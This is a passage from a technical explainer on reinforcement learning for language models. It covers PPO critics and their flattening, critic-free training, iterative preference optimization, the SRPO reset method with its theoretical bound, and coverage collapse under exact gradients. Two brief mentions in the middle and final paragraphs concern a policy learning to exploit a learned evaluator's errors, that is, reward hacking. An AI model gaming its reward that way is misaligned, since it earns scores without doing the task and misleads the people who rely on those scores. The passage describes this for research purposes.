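For an answer of 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.998, so later changes in value count over a typical range of 500 tokens instead of 20. Without this change, the score was 45%. But the answer's final score still gets a weight of only about two parts in a billion at the first token, since 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about e⁻²⁰. For most of the answer, the policy depends almost entirely on the critic. A policy can therefore depend heavily on a learned evaluator without collapsing, provided the evaluator starts out well aligned with the policy and learns from real outcomes.

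*EasyPPO* (2026) traces instability to two other problems with the critic, which persist even with batches of 512 answers. First, developers often exclude answers that hit the length limit before they finish, because their scores are noisy. But a critic trained without them can't learn that a long unfinished answer may run out of space, so *EasyPPO* excludes them from the policy's update and keeps them in the critic's. Second, scores vary much more for some prompts than for others, so *EasyPPO* gives the prompts with more variable scores less weight in the critic's update. It avoided late collapse, a form of degradation that was frequent in the methods used for comparison.

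A critic can also miss the important steps in an answer. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) estimated the true value of partial answers by completing each one several times. The true values often changed sharply at particular points, but the critic's estimates stayed comparatively flat. The training loss contributes to this. For an answer with final score R, the average squared error over all positions is

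(average estimate − R)² + variance of the estimates across positions.

Suppose an answer succeeds, so R = 1. If the critic estimates 0.2 for the first half and 0.8 for the second, its mean squared error is 0.34. A constant estimate of 0.5 has a lower error, 0.25, even if the answer became more promising halfway through. The correct values still minimise the loss over enough successful and failed answers, so this matters mainly when the critic has limited capacity or hasn't finished learning. Consecutive partial answers are also so similar that many of their updates are redundant.

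When λ is low, a flat critic gives little credit to a decisive step because its value estimate barely changes there. This weakens learning but does not by itself reverse the policy's direction, so it is neither oscillation nor degradation. A method designed to reduce the flattening improved results for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Many developers avoid these problems by training without a critic. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that this also saves a lot of memory, since the critic is usually another full-sized language model. But it finds that a learned critic clearly helps on long reasoning tasks, where a single score at the end gives little information about individual steps.

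### Rounds with checked answers

Training in rounds can also use problems whose answers can be checked without relying on the model. In the 2024 method *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, the latest model starts each round by writing several solutions to each problem. A separate evaluator scores the final answers for correctness, and training then favours the better solutions over the worse ones. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 55.6% to more than 81% over several rounds and then levelled off, with no oscillation or degradation in the results.

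When a model judges its own answers, an error in its judgement can affect both the data and the next version of the judge. Wolf and colleagues mention earlier work that repeatedly trained an evaluator on synthetic preferences and improved its score on a reward-model benchmark. That work did not examine whether a policy would learn to exploit the evaluator.

Samanta and colleagues use a model's judgement of its own work more narrowly. In their method, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the model chooses where to try again, but the final answer is still checked externally.

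1. The model writes solutions as a series of separate thoughts until one solution fails.
2. It rereads the failed solution and identifies the first wrong thought.
3. It returns to the point just before that thought and writes four new continuations.
4. Training favours the continuations that reach the right answer. It changes only the probabilities of the new text, so the shared beginning gets neither credit nor blame.

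The model also writes four ordinary solutions from the beginning. A simpler version, Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO), picks the point of return at random.

The theory behind the method adapts conservative policy iteration, which mixes a small share of the greedy policy into the current one. The adapted version assumes a perfect test for *improvable* states, where some action would raise the expected return by at least τ. It collects data and changes the policy only in those states. If they make up a share p of the states the policy visits, a problem with H steps and a maximum reward of R has the bound

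improvement ≥ αHpA − α²H³Rp,

where α is the share of the greedy policy and A is its average advantage in the improvable states. The best α is A/(2H²R), which guarantees an improvement of pA²/(4HR). In the earlier ten-step example, ordinary conservative policy iteration guaranteed an improvement of about 0.0001. If the average advantage of 0.05 in that example comes entirely from a gain of 0.5 in one-tenth of the states, the targeted version guarantees about 0.0006.

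The paper's theorem includes the effect of estimating advantages from samples. For p = 0.1, it requires a hundredth of the data and guarantees five times the improvement. The guaranteed improvement is no longer larger when more than half of all states are improvable. The guarantee covers only one step and assumes that the evaluator can represent the true action values exactly, which rules out the approximation error behind the cycles in earlier examples. SRPO has no critic and uses ordinary gradient updates, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it directly.

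Samanta and colleagues trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks, using three seeds. SRPO had the best result on six benchmarks for the smaller model and seven for the larger one, while random resets performed about as well as GRPO. Most gains were outside the subject of the training problems. The larger model solved 26.0% of olympiad problems before training and 25.5% after SRPO, but its score on a physics benchmark rose from 26.6% to 45.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points.

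In a programming test, SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, checked where the failed solutions first went wrong. About half of SRPO's resets came early enough to remove the error. At least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time after these resets, compared with 16.3% when the error remained. The model's choice of where to reset was therefore useful even though it was often wrong. A bad choice could waste an attempt, but it could not turn a wrong answer into a rewarded one.

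SRPO's results show neither oscillation nor a general decline. However, SCoRe, a comparison method that trains a model to correct its first attempt, degraded the smaller model's score in physics, a subject outside the training data, from 45.4% to 29.4%. The benchmark scores come from before and after training, so they can't show whether any method cycled in between.

### A failure without evaluation error

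Training can also stall when every reward and gradient is exact. Huang and colleagues study how often a policy produces the best answer. They define *coverage* as the average, over prompts, of

1/(probability of a best answer).

This is the expected number of answers one must generate before finding a best one, so a lower number is better.

For any target gap ε of at most 1/64, there is a problem in which the original policy's coverage is at most 6, but coverage grows exponentially large in 1/√ε at some point during training. This happens even though training uses gradient ascent on the exact expected reward and the average reward rises at every step. Getting within ε of the best reward then takes a number of steps at least proportional to that coverage divided by α√ε, where α is the learning rate. No two answers share a parameter in this problem, so function approximation doesn't cause the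 failure either.

A larger version of the earlier three-answer example shows how far this can go. Suppose the policy now chooses among 22 answers:

| Answer | Reward | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Second-best | 0.95 | 1/2 |
| Each of 20 bad answers | 0 | 1/60 |

The gradient again favours the second-best answer because the policy chooses it more often. The changes in the answers' logits (softmax scores) sum to zero, so the other two answers together gain what the bad ones lose.

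With very small steps, the 20 bad answers together lose 14.2 units before the trend reverses. The second-best answer gains 11.9 of these and the best answer gains 2.2. The average reward rises from 0.64 to about 0.95, while the probability of the best answer falls from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 49,000. The best answer's gradient is then so small that, at a learning rate of 0.2, the answer needs more than two million further steps to become common. Drawing 26 answers from the original policy and keeping the best one would have found the best answer with 99% probability.

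The true return never falls, so this is neither oscillation nor degradation as defined here. But someone who watched only the average reward would see it rise quickly and then level off, and could easily conclude that the policy had learned all it could.

A penalty for leaving the original policy doesn't prevent this, but a strong penalty can if training repeatedly resets the reference policy to the latest one. If each round is solved exactly, every answer's probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. The best answer has the largest multiplier, so its probability can't fall. In the example with β = 1, that probability reaches 75% after 44 rounds. Real training solves each round only approximately, but Huang and colleagues prove that several such methods still reach a near-optimal policy efficiently. In one experiment with exact gradients, resetting the reference every 100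 steps kept coverage improving and avoided the long plateau.

This seems to contradict the result from Wolf and colleagues, whose runs did worst when each round continued from the latest policy. Those runs also reset the reference, since they measured the penalty from that policy. But their penalty was too weak to keep each round's changes small, and their reward came from a learned model. The latest policy is a better starting point when the reward is the true one, but a policy trained on a learned reward may already exploit the evaluator's errors, and continuing from it carries the damage into the next round.
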